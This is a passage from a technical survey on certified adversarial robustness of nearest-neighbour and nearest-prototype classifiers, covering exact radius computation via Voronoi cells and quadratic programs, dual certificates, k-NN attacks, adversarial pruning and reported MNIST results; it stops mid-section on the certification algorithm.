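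### Why the computation avoids the Voronoi diagram

The Voronoi cell of a training example is the set of points closer to it than to any other training example. 1-NN gives every point in a cell the same label, so the exact radius is the distance from the input to the nearest wrong-class cell. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) describe the computation this way in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. They found the method independently of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), whom they credit with the same idea in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*.

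A full Voronoi diagram can be too large to compute in high dimensions. It lists every face and corner of every cell, and their number can grow like $n^{\lceil d/2\rceil}$ for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, this growth rate gives $60{,}000^{392}$, a number with more than 1,800 digits.

At most $n-1$ linear inequalities define a cell, one for each other training example. A quadratic programming solver can find the closest point of the cell from these inequalities, without a list of the cell's faces and corners. Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed in 1980 how to solve convex quadratic programs in polynomial time. Since there are fewer than $n$ programs, the whole computation takes polynomial time too.

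Wang and colleagues omit the cell constraints that compare $w_j$ with other wrong-class examples, which leaves about 6,000 constraints per program on MNIST instead of 59,999. This can lower an individual $r_j$ but not the final minimum, because an input that is even closer to another wrong-class example is still misclassified.

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, prove the polynomial-time result in order to find counterfactual explanations, which tell a user what would have to change in an input for it to receive another label. The closest counterfactual explanation is the minimal adversarial perturbation. Their proof also deals with ties. If the classifier resolves ties in favour of the original label, the point found by the quadratic program keeps that label, so one must move slightly beyond it.

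### Certificates from the dual problem

Computing the exact radius takes polynomial time, but that can still be far too long. An MNIST image has about 54,000 wrong-class training examples, with one program to solve for each. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver took 20 seconds for a single program with $n = 6{,}000$. At that rate, one input would take more than 12 days.

They therefore solve the dual problem. Fix a wrong-class prototype $w_j$ and write $v_i = w_j - w_i$ and $c_i = \tfrac12(\|z-w_j\|^2 - \|z-w_i\|^2)$, so that the constraints read $\langle v_i, \delta\rangle \ge c_i$. Give each right-class prototype a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and let $s = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$. The dual problem is to maximise

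$$D(\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_i c_i - \tfrac12\|s\|^2 .$$

Every choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on $r_j$, and the proof is short. Let δ be any change that satisfies the constraints. Since $\tfrac12\|\delta - s\|^2$ cannot be negative,

$$\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2 \;\ge\; \langle s,\delta\rangle - \tfrac12\|s\|^2 \;=\; \sum_i \lambda_i\langle v_i,\delta\rangle - \tfrac12\|s\|^2 \;\ge\; D(\lambda).$$

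Hence $r_j \ge \sqrt{2D(\lambda)}$ whenever $D(\lambda)$ is positive. One set of multipliers for each wrong-class prototype gives a lower bound on each $r_j$, and the smallest of these bounds is a certificate for the input. The multipliers that maximize $D(\lambda)$ give $r_j$ exactly, unless $w_j$ coincides with a right-class prototype. Any δ that satisfies the constraints of any one of the programs is a successful attack.

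The pairwise bound is a special case. If only one multiplier differs from zero, its best value is $c_i/\|v_i\|^2$, and $\sqrt{2D}$ equals $\rho_{ij}$. For each wrong-class prototype one may use the largest of its pairwise bounds, which gives the certificate

$$\min_j \max_i \rho_{ij} \;\le\; \text{exact radius},$$

without solving any program. In the running example it is the larger of 1.819 and 1.414. Voráček and Hein add a test for whether this bound is already exact. One takes the point at which the deciding pair is tied and checks whether any other right-class prototype is closer to it. If none is, the point lies on the decision boundary and no program is necessary. The running example fails the test because of $a_2$, but for 4,000 learned prototypes on MNIST about a third of the correctly classified test images passed it.

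The dual problem is also faster to solve because most of the optimal multipliers are zero. A multiplier can be positive only if the closest boundary point is equally far from $w_j$ and $w_i$, which is true for few right-class examples. In 100 programs from MNIST, an average of about 50 multipliers per program were positive, fewer than 1% of the total. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell likewise note that very few training examples shape any one Voronoi cell.

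Wang and colleagues use this in a greedy coordinate ascent solver. It starts with all multipliers at zero, picks the one whose gradient allows the largest move, sets it to its best value while the others stay fixed, and repeats. In the running example, it updates the multiplier for $a_1$ first and then alternates between those for $a_2$ and $a_1$. The certified radius is 1.819, 1.881, 1.897 and 1.901 after the first four steps and converges to 1.903, with multipliers of 0.36 for $a_1$ and 0.23 for $a_2$. Stopping early gives a smaller but still valid certificate.

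### Skipping most of the work

Two screening rules reduce the work further. The first removes whole programs. Once the algorithm has found a label-changing perturbation of length ε, it can ignore any wrong-class prototype with a pairwise bound above ε. Suppose the running example had another wrong-class prototype at $(-5,0)$. Its pairwise bound with $a_1$ is $24/(2\sqrt{26}) \approx 2.35$, which is more than 1.903, so the algorithm need not solve its program.

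The second rule removes constraints from a program. Moving the input to $w_j$ satisfies every constraint, so the shortest solution is no longer than $R = \|z - w_j\|$. After a change of at most $R$, the input is within $2R$ of $w_j$. A right-class prototype more than $3R$ from $z$ is still more than $2R$ from the changed input, so it cannot affect the solution. The paper's rule also uses the distance between $w_i$ and $w_j$, so it can discard more constraints than this argument does.

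The complete algorithm for one input is as follows.

1. Sort the wrong-class examples by their distance to $z$, and set ε to infinity.
2. Take the next wrong-class example and compute its pairwise bounds with a few right-class examples (eight in the experiments). If any of these bounds exceeds ε, skip the example.
3. Otherwise, remove the constraints that cannot matter and solve the dual problem by greedy coordinate ascent.
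4. If the resulting radius is smaller than ε, replace ε by it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no wrong-class examples remain. The final ε is the exact radius.

Sorting matters because a nearby wrong-class example tends to give a small ε early, which rules out many later programs. On MNIST, screening left an average of 2.5 of about 54,000 programs per image with sorting, and 25.5 without it. Unlike stopping the dual solver early, stopping this loop early gives an ε that is the size of a successful attack, and a smaller attack may exist.

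### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table shows mean ℓ2 values for 100 correctly classified test images from each dataset, and mean running times per image, which are the paper's totals divided by 100.

| Method | What it gives | MNIST: mean | MNIST: time per image | Fashion-MNIST: mean | Fashion-MNIST: time per image |
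|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise bound | certified radius | 1.370 | 1.0 s | 1.073 | 1.0 s |
| Full algorithm | exact radius | 1.491 | 1.8 s | 1.128 | 1.3 s |
| First ten programs only | attack | 1.491 | 1.1 s | 1.128 | 0.7 s |
| First program only | attack | 1.530 | 0.4 s | 1.142 | 0.4 s |
| Gradient attack on a smooth substitute | attack | 1.616 | 1.6 s | 1.264 | 1.5 s |
| Straight line to a wrong-class example, best of ten | attack | 1.755 | 5.1 s | 1.413 | 5.0 s |
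| Straight line to the mean of another class | attack | 4.561 | 0.4 s | 4.179 | 0.4 s |

The pairwise bound reaches 92% of the exact radius on MNIST and 95% on Fashion-MNIST. Computing it instead of the exact radius saves less than half the time, so there is little reason to use it with 1-NN. Solving only the first ten quadratic programs gives the exact mean radius to three decimals, but the remaining checks are needed to prove that these attacks are the best possible. The best earlier attack, on a smooth substitute, overestimates the mean radius by 8% on MNIST and 12% on Fashion-MNIST.

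These times come from a server with one processor and one graphics card. Elsewhere the paper reports 8.3 seconds per MNIST image when images are not processed in parallel, or 36.7 seconds without sorting, so the times in the table probably depend on processing several images at once. On a tenth of the MNIST training set, greedy coordinate ascent was more than 60 times faster than three standard solvers. Using fewer prototypes also reduces the time. Voráček and Hein needed 0.49 seconds per image for their 4,000 learned prototypes, with an average of 1.77 quadratic programs.

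One hundred images is a small sample, but later results agree with the result from it. Voráček and Hein computed exact radii for 1-NN on MNIST and found a certified robust accuracy (CRA) of 52.1% at radius 1.5 and 23.7% at radius 2.

### Changes measured in ℓ∞

The constraints depend only on the decision distance, so as long as this is ℓ2, one can measure δ in another threat norm without changing them. For ℓ∞ the task becomes a linear program that minimises a number $v$ under the additional constraints $-v \le \delta_m \le v$ for every coordinate $m$. In the running example the exact radius is 1.9 under ℓ∞ and 2 under ℓ1.

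Yang and colleagues computed exact ℓ∞ radii for 1-NN on nine two-class datasets, again for 100 correctly classified inputs each. The best of three earlier attacks found changes 1.2 to 2.8 times as large as the exact radius, depending on the dataset. For ones and sevens from MNIST, reduced to 25 features, the mean exact radius was 0.070, but the best earlier attack found changes averaging 0.161, which would overstate the classifier's robustness by more than a factor of two.

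They also used the exact radius to evaluate adversarial pruning, a defence that deletes as few training examples as possible so that any two remaining examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest set to delete. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary. At $r = 0.3$, pruning multiplied the mean exact radius by between 1.19 and 4.69. Adding adversarial examples to the training set, the usual defence for neural networks, reduced the radius on eight of the nine datasets. Because these averages cover only correctly classified inputs, they do not show how much pruning reduces accuracy.

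Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a guarantee for 1-NN that also depends on the distance between classes. Suppose that all possible unmodified inputs of different classes are at least $2\rho$ apart and that each has a right-class training example within distance $\eta$. After a change of size $\varepsilon$, an input is at most $\eta + \varepsilon$ from a right-class example and at least $2\rho - \varepsilon$ from every wrong-class one. 1-NN therefore labels it correctly if $\eta < 2(\rho - \varepsilon)$. Unlike a certificate, this guarantee covers all inputs in advance, but its conditions are so demanding that MNIST does not meet them even for $\varepsilon = 0$, since 1-NN misclassifies about 3% of the unmodified test images.

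### The comparison with a neural network

Wang and colleagues also compared 1-NN with a small convolutional network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. On MNIST, the network's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 18.3% under attack, and a standard verification method could not certify any images. 1-NN had an accuracy of 96.6% and an exact robust accuracy of 72.9%. Its lead in robustness was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the network's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 18.2% under attack, while 1-NN had an accuracy of 76.5% and an exact robust accuracy of 21.8%.

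The paper mentions no robust training for the network, and a network without such training is easy to beat on robustness. The paper concludes only that 1-NN may be more robust for some simple data, but makes too many errors on datasets such as CIFAR-10 even without an attack.

Voráček and Hein's 2022 results weaken the 2019 comparison. On MNIST at the same ℓ∞ radius, they report a CRA of 78.3% for 1-NN and 87.6% for a network that Croce and Hein had trained for certified robustness. The 1-NN figure is higher than the 72.9% from 2019, perhaps partly because Voráček and Hein excluded changes that push pixels outside the valid range. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, however, 1-NN had a CRA of 93.6%, compared with 89.6% for the same network.

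## k nearest neighbours: why the exact radius becomes hard

Under 1-NN, an attacker only needs to move the input closer to one wrong-class example than to every right-class example. Under k-NN, the attacker needs a majority, so the input has to be close to several wrong-class examples at once, though a few right-class examples may be even closer. An exact method has to consider every way of choosing these examples.

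For simplicity, assume two classes and an odd k. Let $m = (k+1)/2$ be the number of votes needed for a majority, so $m = 2$ when k = 3. (Earlier, $m$ denoted the hypothesis margin.)

### Cells for sets of neighbours

An order-k Voronoi cell is the set of inputs that share the same k nearest training examples. All inputs in a cell get the same votes and therefore the same label. With $n$ training examples, an input lies in the cell if each of the k examples is closer to it than each of the other $n-k$. This gives $k(n-k)$ linear inequalities, so the cell is convex and flat-sided. Finding the point in a single cell closest to a given input is therefore still a quadratic program, as with 1-NN.

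The exact radius becomes hard to compute because there can be as many as $\binom{n}{k}$ cells, one for every set of $k$ examples, as Yang and colleagues note. For a fixed $k$ this number is polynomial in $n$, so the exact method takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with $k$.

The running example needs two more points to show this, a right-class example $a_3 = (-3,0)$ and a wrong-class example $b_2 = (0,-4)$. The input is still $z = (0,0)$, the other right-class examples are still $a_1 = (0,1)$ and $a_2 = (2,-2)$, and the wrong-class example $b = (4,0)$ is now called $b_1$. The five examples form ten sets of three. Seven have a right-class majority, and the other three, which contain $b_1$, $b_2$ and one of the right-class examples, have a wrong-class majority.

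Two of those three sets have an empty cell. The example $a_2$ lies halfway between $b_1$ and $b_2$, so no input can be closer to both of them than to $a_2$. That leaves $\{a_2, b_1, b_2\}$. Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ must both be at least as close as $a_1$ and $a_3$, and the constraints that matter are

$$4\delta_1 - \delta_2 \ge 7.5, \qquad -\delta_2 \ge 1.5.$$

The shortest solution is $\delta = (1.5, -1.5)$, so the exact radius for k = 3 is its length, 2.121. With the same five examples, the exact radius of 1-NN is only 1.581, because moving to $(-0.5, -1.5)$ is enough to reach $b_2$'s region.

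Real data has too many sets to go through, even by computer. On MNIST, 1-NN requires solving at most about 54,000 programs per image. For k = 3, with all the wrong digits treated as one class, there are nearly 9 trillion ways to choose two wrong-class examples and one right-class example. For k = 5, there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose three and two. Many of the corresponding cells are presumably empty, but finding out which ones takes further work. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a faster exact algorithm exists.

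### Two cheap certificates

The triangle inequality still gives a certificate. Let $d^+_{(m)}$ be the distance from the input to the m-th closest right-class example and $d^-_{(m)}$ the distance to the m-th closest wrong-class example. After a change of size $r$, at least $m$ right-class examples are within $d^+_{(m)} + r$, and at most $m-1$ wrong-class examples are closer than $d^-_{(m)} - r$. If the first number is smaller than the second, at most $m-1$ wrong-class examples can come before the m-th right-class one. Those $m$ right-class examples are then all among the $2m-1 = k$ nearest, and they win the vote. The certified radius is therefore

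$$\tfrac12\left(d^-_{(m)} - d^+_{(m)}\right).$$

For k = 1 this is the hypothesis margin, and it holds for the same distances.

Under ℓ2 the pairwise bounds $\rho_{ij}$ give a better certificate. To change the label, an attacker must get at least $m$ wrong-class examples into the k nearest, so at most $m-1$ of the k can be from the right class.

1. Take one of these wrong-class examples, $w_j$. The changed input must be at least as close to $w_j$ as to every right-class example except those $m-1$.
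2. At best, the exceptions remove the $m-1$ largest pairwise bounds for $w_j$. The change must therefore be at least as long as the m-th largest bound, which we can call $D_j$.
3. The same is true of all $m$ wrong-class examples, so the change is at least as long as the largest of their $D_j$. The attacker does best to pick the $m$ examples with the smallest $D_j$, and the largest of those is the m-th smallest overall.

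In short,

$$\text{exact radius} \;\ge\; \underset{j}{m\text{-th smallest}}\;\; \underset{i}{m\text{-th largest}}\;\; \rho_{ij},$$

where $i$ runs over the right-class examples and $j$ over the wrong-class ones. Wang and colleagues gave this formula in 2019, after working it out for k = 3. Much the same group, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, stated it as a theorem and proved it for a wider family of distances that includes ℓ2. The cost doesn't depend on k, since the pairwise bounds are the same for every k and only the selection changes. One may also save time by using only some of the right-class examples, and the result is a smaller but still valid radius.

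With more than two classes, treating all wrong classes as one keeps the certificate valid. The certificate then misses some stable inputs, because a class can win a three-way vote with fewer than $m$ votes.

In the running example, the second-largest pairwise bound is 1.414 for both $b_1$ and $b_2$, so the certificate is 1.414. The table compares k = 3 with k = 1 for the same five points.

| | k = 1 | k = 3 |
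|---|---|---|
| Certificate from the triangle inequality | 1.5 | 0.586 |
| Certificate from pairwise bounds | 1.5 | 1.414 |
| Exact radius | 1.581 | 2.121 |

The exact radius rises with k, but both certificates fall. The attacker has to approach $b_1$ and $b_2$ at the same time, which takes a larger perturbation because they lie in different directions. The second certificate leaves out this increase because it treats each hyperplane separately.

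### How loose the bound is on images

The same pattern appears on MNIST. Wang and colleagues computed certificates and attacks for 100 correctly classified test images in a two-class problem, zeros against eights. Their attack picks $m$ nearby wrong-class examples and solves a quadratic program for a perturbation that makes them closest. Right-class examples with positive multipliers are those whose constraints limited the solution, so the attack exempts $m-1$ of them and solves the program again. Any solution changes the label, so its length is an upper bound on the exact radius.

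| Mean ℓ2 size | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate from pairwise bounds | 2.268 | 2.230 | 2.201 | 2.193 | 2.183 |
| Attack by quadratic programs | 2.494 | 3.089 | 3.417 | 3.636 | 3.786 |
| Straight line to a wrong-class cluster | 2.894 | 3.718 | 3.903 | 4.085 | 4.173 |

The paper describes these bounds as tight. That is fair for k = 1, where the radius found by the attack is 10% above the certified radius, but at k = 9 the gap is 73%. Some of that gap may come from a weak attack, since nobody knows the exact radii for k = 9. Still, the certificate can't show any benefit from voting, even if there is one.

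The 2020 experiments used k = 11, all ten digits and a sample of 1,000 test images. With the plain ℓ2 distance, Wang and colleagues certified 64.0% of the images at radius 1 and 38.2% at radius 1.5. Under their attack, 89.6% of the images kept the right label at radius 1 and 84.5% at radius 1.5. True robust accuracy at radius 1.5 could therefore be anywhere between 38% and 85%. The exact value for 1-NN in the same paper is 47.9%, so these numbers don't show whether 11-NN is more or less robust than 1-NN.

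That experiment used the Boundary Attack, a general method that relies only on the labels a classifier returns. This choice probably explains a good part of the gap, because attacks designed for k-NN find much smaller changes.

### Searching for the smallest change

Yang and colleagues search only nearby cells instead of all of them. They take the 50 closest training examples with a different label, find the cell that contains each one, and solve one convex program per cell. For k > 1, an implementation should also check the vote in each cell, since the neighbours of a wrong-class example can outvote it. On their nine two-class datasets, this search found smaller ℓ∞ changes for 3-NN than three earlier attacks did, by a factor of about 1.05 to 2.5. For ones against sevens from MNIST, reduced to 25 features, the mean change was 0.097, compared with 0.221 for the best earlier attack.

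The 3-NN values are only upper bounds, because an unvisited cell may contain a smaller change that alters the prediction. They are larger than the exact 1-NN radii on all nine datasets, which would be good evidence for voting if the 3-NN values were exact too.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, avoid the cells altogether and use gradient descent. A vote has no useful gradient, so they minimise a smooth-enough substitute:

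$$\sum_i \max\left\{ w_i\left(\|g_i - (z+\delta)\|_2^2 - \eta^2\right) + \Delta,\; 0 \right\} + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

The points $g_i$ are a few nearby training examples, half from a wrong class ($w_i = 1$) and half from the right class ($w_i = -1$). The threshold η is the distance from the changed input to its k-th nearest neighbour. The sum penalises wrong-class examples outside this distance and right-class examples inside it. The small constant Δ prevents ties, and the last term keeps the change to the input small. As the input moves, its neighbours change, so the algorithm picks new examples and a new threshold every 20 steps. It also restarts from nearby wrong-class examples in case the first run gets stuck.

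The comparison used the task of telling threes from fives in MNIST, with all 784 pixels but only 1,000 training images per digit. The times are totals for 100 images.

| k | Method | Mean ℓ2 size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All cells (exact) | 2.475 | 30 hours |
| 1 | Nearby cells | 2.475 | 2 hours |
| 1 | Gradient attack | 2.748 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Nearby cells | 2.986 | 11 hours |
| 3 | Gradient attack | 2.967 | 5 minutes |
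| 5 | Nearby cells | 3.247 | 44 hours |
| 5 | Gradient attack | 3.091 | 5 minutes |

At k = 1, searching the nearby cells is sufficient, and the gradient attack overshoots the exact mean by 11%. At k = 5, the cell search does 5% worse than the gradient attack despite taking about 500 times as long, and the 50 cells it searches are a tiny fraction of the total. Neither method gives a certificate at k = 5, and since the gradient attack overshoots at k = 1, it may well overshoot here too.

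A weak attack can make k-NN look more robust than it is. On the full MNIST training set with k = 5, the same two researchers' earlier gradient attack needed changes with a mean size of 3.32 and failed on 3% of the images. Their new attack succeeded on all of them with a mean of 2.19.

A third approach can give a certificate as well as an attack. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, a later paper by Sitawarin and other co-authors, describes a search that expands from the input through the order-k cells. Crossing a face of a cell swaps one of the k neighbours for an example outside the set, so the neighbouring cells are easy to list. In the running example, the search starts in the cell of $\{a_1, a_2, a_3\}$. It can cross into $\{a_1, a_2, b_1\}$ at a distance of 0.5 and into $\{a_1, a_2, b_2\}$ at 0.7, and both cells still have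 a majority from the correct class. The first wrongly labelled cell is $\{a_2, b_1, b_2\}$, at a distance of 2.121.

The search visits cells in order of distance and finds the exact radius if it runs to the end. If time runs out first, every cell up to the distance reached has the right label, so that distance is a certified radius. In the example, stopping the search at distance 2 would certify a radius of 2, whereas pairwise bounds certify only 1.414. However, the number of nearby cells can grow very fast with k and the number of features, so the radius certified before time runs out may be small on images.

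### Whether voting makes a classifier robust

Whether k-NN should be robust at all is a separate question. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) studied how the exact ℓ2 radius changes as the training set grows without limit. They assume two classes and write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that an input at $x$ has label 1.

Their first theorem shows that, for any fixed k, the radius of k-NN at $x$ converges to zero in probability. It assumes that the inputs have a probability density, that $\eta$ is continuous near $x$, and that $\eta(x)$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so that the label at $x$ is partly random. For example, if 10% of the labels around $x$ are 0 and the rest are 1, three neighbours have a majority of 0s with probability 2.8%. With enough training data, even a tiny ball around $x$ contains hundreds of separate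 spots, each with its own three neighbours, and at least one spot will almost certainly have a majority of 0s.

The accuracy of 1-NN drops only slightly, although its radius goes to zero wherever the labels are uncertain. If the best possible classifier has an error rate of 10%, the accuracy of 1-NN converges to 82%. More data makes the radius problem worse because it adds more small regions where the predicted label differs from its surroundings.

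The negative theorem doesn't apply where labels are certain. In the interior of such regions, k-NN is both accurate and robust for large samples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe their guarantee for 1-NN as the complement of this theorem.

The positive result for uncertain labels requires k to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, where $d$ is the number of features. Then, with high probability, the average label among the k nearest examples is close to its expected value at all points simultaneously. Under some continuity conditions, the region where k-NN is robust approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true $\eta$ to pick the more probable label at every point. For accuracy alone, it is enough that k grows without limit while $k/n$ goes to zero. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri leave open whether robustness needs the faster rate.

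For MNIST, $\sqrt{dn \log n}$ is about 23,000, ignoring the unspecified constant factor. There are only about 6,000 training images of each digit, so a vote among 23,000 neighbours would make little sense. The paper calls such values too high for practical use and proposes cleaning the training set and using 1-NN instead.

### Adversarial pruning

Yang and colleagues used adversarial pruning to separate the classes by $2r$. The triangle inequality shows why this should help k-NN as well as 1-NN. Suppose that, after pruning, an input has $m$ right-class examples within distance $t$. Every wrong-class example is at least $2r$ from each of these, so it is at least $2r - t$ from the input. Half the gap between the wrong-class and right-class distances is therefore at least $r - t$, which is a certified radius if pruning, voting and the threat all use the same distance. There is no guarantee if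 the input is so far from examples of its own class that $t \geq r$.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's version first marks the examples whose labels a large vote confidently confirms, and never deletes them. For large samples, the resulting 1-NN classifier is robust where the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust. Yang and colleagues object that the Bayes-optimal classifier may be the wrong target, because its boundary can run through regions where inputs are dense. They instead define an r-optimal classifier, which maximises the probability that an input is both correctly labelled and at least $r$ from the boundary. For $r = 0$, it is the Bayes-optimal classifier.

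Pruning approximates this classifier on a finite sample by keeping the largest possible set of examples with the required separation. Yang and colleagues argued for this but did not prove convergence. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved it in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) for nearest neighbours and for kernel classifiers, which let all examples vote with weights that depend on distance. Like the earlier theorems, their result holds in the limit of large samples and gives no radius for a particular input.

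In the experiments, pruning at $r = 0.3$ raised the mean size of the changes found for 3-NN on all nine datasets, by factors between 1.13 and 3.31. Accuracy also fell sharply on some datasets, as can be seen in the following five.

| Dataset | Training examples kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in mean attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 11,128 of 13,007 | 98.5% | 96.0% | × 1.13 |
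| Breast cancer | 473 of 483 | 97.5% | 96.0% | × 1.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt against shirt | 7,348 of 12,000 | 79.5% | 75.0% | × 1.75 |
| Diabetes | 379 of 568 | 75.5% | 65.5% | × 2.97 |
| Fourclass (two features) | 453 of 662 | 99.5% | 75.0% | × 3.09 |

The largest gains are the least convincing, because pruning at a large $r$ deletes most of the smaller class and moves the classifier towards giving every input the same label. A classifier that does this is perfectly robust, whatever its accuracy. On the diabetes data, pruning at $r = 0.5$ produces a 3-NN classifier of this kind, which is right 66.0% of the time. The classifier pruned at $r = 0.3$ is no more accurate.

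A small $r$ avoids this but may achieve nothing. At $r = 0.1$, pruning removed only three of the 13,007 ones and sevens, and the mean attack size for 3-NN fell slightly, from 0.097 to 0.094. The 3-NN sizes come from the search over nearby cells, so a difference that small could be due to the search rather than the classifier. For 1-NN, where the radii are exact, Yang and colleagues' pruning gave a larger mean radius on five of the nine datasets than the version that keeps confident examples, and the same mean radius on the other four.

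## Prototypes trained on their own certificate under the ℓ2 distance

The certificates for 1-NN and k-NN treat the stored points as fixed. Voráček and Hein instead learn prototypes that maximize the certified radius, producing a provably adversarially robust nearest-prototype classifier (PNPC). It labels an input by its single closest prototype, which avoids the difficulties of voting, and its main version uses the ℓ2 distance for this decision. The pairwise bound is a suitable certificate for training because it takes little compute and stays close to the exact radius. It has to be recomputed at every training step because the prototypes move, and if it were loose, training would improve the bound without improving the classifier much.

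### One formula for every threat norm

As with 1-NN, a change δ brings the input $z$ at least as close to a wrong-class prototype $w_j$ as to a right-class prototype $w_i$ if $\langle w_j - w_i, \delta\rangle \ge c_{ij}$. Here $c_{ij}$ is half the amount by which the squared ℓ2 distance from $z$ to $w_j$ exceeds the one from $z$ to $w_i$. By Hölder's inequality, the size of δ in the threat norm $q$ must therefore be at least

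$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\|w_j - w_i\|_{q^*}},$$

where $q^*$ is the dual of $q$. Since some δ always reaches equality, this is the exact distance to the boundary between the two prototypes. Only the denominator depends on the threat norm. The denominators don't involve the input either, so once training is over, a program can compute them once and reuse them for every image.

The certificate for the whole classifier is again $\min_j \max_i \rho_{ij}$, where $i$ ranges over the right-class prototypes and $j$ over the wrong-class ones. The table gives the results for the running example, with $z = (0,0)$, right-class prototypes $a_1 = (0,1)$ and $a_2 = (2,-2)$, and wrong-class prototype $b = (4,0)$.

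| Threat norm | Bound from $a_1$ | Bound from $a_2$ | Certificate | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1.875 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | 1.819 | 1.414 | 1.819 | 1.903 |
| ℓ∞ | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The deciding prototype can change with the threat norm. An ℓ1 attacker does best to put the whole perturbation into one coordinate. The first coordinates of $a_1$ and $b$ differ by 4 and those of $a_2$ and $b$ by only 2, so it takes a larger change to tie $a_2$ and $b$ than to tie $a_1$ and $b$. Under ℓ∞, where the certificate is loosest, the smallest change that ties $a_1$ and $b$ leads to $(1.5, -1.5)$, which keeps the right label because it is very close to $a_2$.

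Without this formula, one would have to convert an ℓ2 radius into an ℓ∞ radius. On MNIST this means dividing by 28, which gives as large a radius as the formula only in the worst case, when two prototypes differ by the same amount in every pixel. Prototypes of two digits differ a lot in some pixels and hardly at all in the corners of the image. The ℓ1 norm of their difference is then well below 28 times its ℓ2 norm, so the formula certifies a correspondingly larger ℓ∞ radius.

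### Why the bound never falls below the hypothesis margin

The comparison with the hypothesis margin $m = \tfrac12(d^- - d^+)$ makes sense only for ℓ2 changes, because the margin certifies no others here. Let $w^+$ be the right-class prototype closest to $z$, at distance $d^+$, and let $w_j$ be any wrong-class prototype, at distance $d_j$. By the factored formula for LVQ, the pairwise bound $\rho_{+j}$ is $\tfrac12(d_j - d^+)$ times a fraction that is at least 1. The rest of the proof extends this result from one pair to the whole classifier.

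1. No wrong-class prototype is closer than $d^-$, so $\tfrac12(d_j - d^+)$ is at least $m$, and so is $\rho_{+j}$.
2. Since this is true of every wrong-class prototype, the smallest $\rho_{+j}$ is also at least $m$.
3. Taking the largest bound over all right-class prototypes, instead of only the one from $w^+$, can't make the result smaller.

The second step already gives a certificate, $\min_j \rho_{+j}$, which needs only the closest right-class prototype. For a classifier with 400 prototypes in each of ten classes, it takes 3,600 pairwise bounds per image, compared with 400 × 3,600 = 1.44 million for the full certificate. This shortcut can be looser than the full certificate. In the running example, the closest right-class prototype is $a_1$, so the shortcut gives the same result under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but 1.875 instead of 2 under ℓ1.

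### Checking whether the bound is exact

The exactness test described for 1-NN takes the closest point at which the deciding pair is tied. If no other right-class prototype is closer to that point, the certificate equals the exact radius. The test works for every threat norm, but a failure does not always mean that the bound is loose. Under ℓ1, several tied points may be equally close to $z$. In the running example, $a_2$ and $b$ are tied at both $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are both at ℓ1 distance 2 from $z$. The test passes at $(2,0)$ but fails at $(1,1)$ because $a_1$ is closer, at distance 1. A program that picks $(1,1)$ will therefore solve an unnecessary optimization problem to find that the radius is 2. Under ℓ2 the closest point is unique, so a failure does mean that the bound is loose, unless two wrong-class prototypes are tied for the smallest bound.

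### Using the pixel range

The formula for $\rho_{ij}$ allows any change, including changes that would make a pixel darker than black. Earlier certificates for these classifiers also allowed such changes, although excluding them can only enlarge the radius.

Suppose that coordinates in the running example can't be negative. The shortest ℓ2 change that ties $a_1$ and $b$ leads to $(1.765, -0.441)$, which is no longer valid. The second coordinate is already zero, so it can't be lowered to bring the input closer to the boundary. The first coordinate must therefore rise to 1.875, which raises the certificate from 1.819 to 1.875. Under ℓ∞ the certificate rises from 1.5 to 1.875, because the original change lowered the second coordinate as much as it raised the first. The exact radii stay the same here, since the smallest changes that alter the label were already valid. The restriction applies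 only to inputs, so prototypes may lie outside the range, as $a_2$ does.

With this restriction there is no longer a closed formula, but the solution is still simple. Under ℓ2, the attacker moves the input in the direction $w_j - w_i$, and each pixel stops when it reaches 0 or 1:

$$x(t) = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\ z + t\,(w_j - w_i)\right)\right),$$

where the minimum and maximum apply to each pixel separately. The bound is the distance from $z$ at the smallest $t$ for which the two prototypes are tied. Under ℓ∞ every pixel moves at the same speed, up or down according to the sign of its coordinate in $w_j - w_i$. Sorting the pixels by when they stop is enough to find the tie, so the cost is of the order of $d \log d$ for $d$ pixels, compared with $d$ for the closed formula.

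The range matters for MNIST because most of each image is plain black. Wherever the wrong-class prototype is darker than the right-class one at a black pixel, the attacker gains nothing by changing that pixel. The range also matters for ℓ1 changes because, without it, the best attack puts the whole change on a single pixel, even though no pixel can change by more than 1. Voráček and Hein report a mean certified ℓ1 radius of 11.77 with the range, and a change of that size must involve at least 12 pixels.

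Such a certificate holds only if the classifier never receives an input outside the range. Ordinary image files can't store out-of-range values, but a program that accepts arbitrary numbers would have to check its inputs.

### The certification algorithm

The algorithm first computes the bounds that are quick to compute, and solves optimization problems only where those bounds do not determine the answer. For a correctly classified input, it works as follows.

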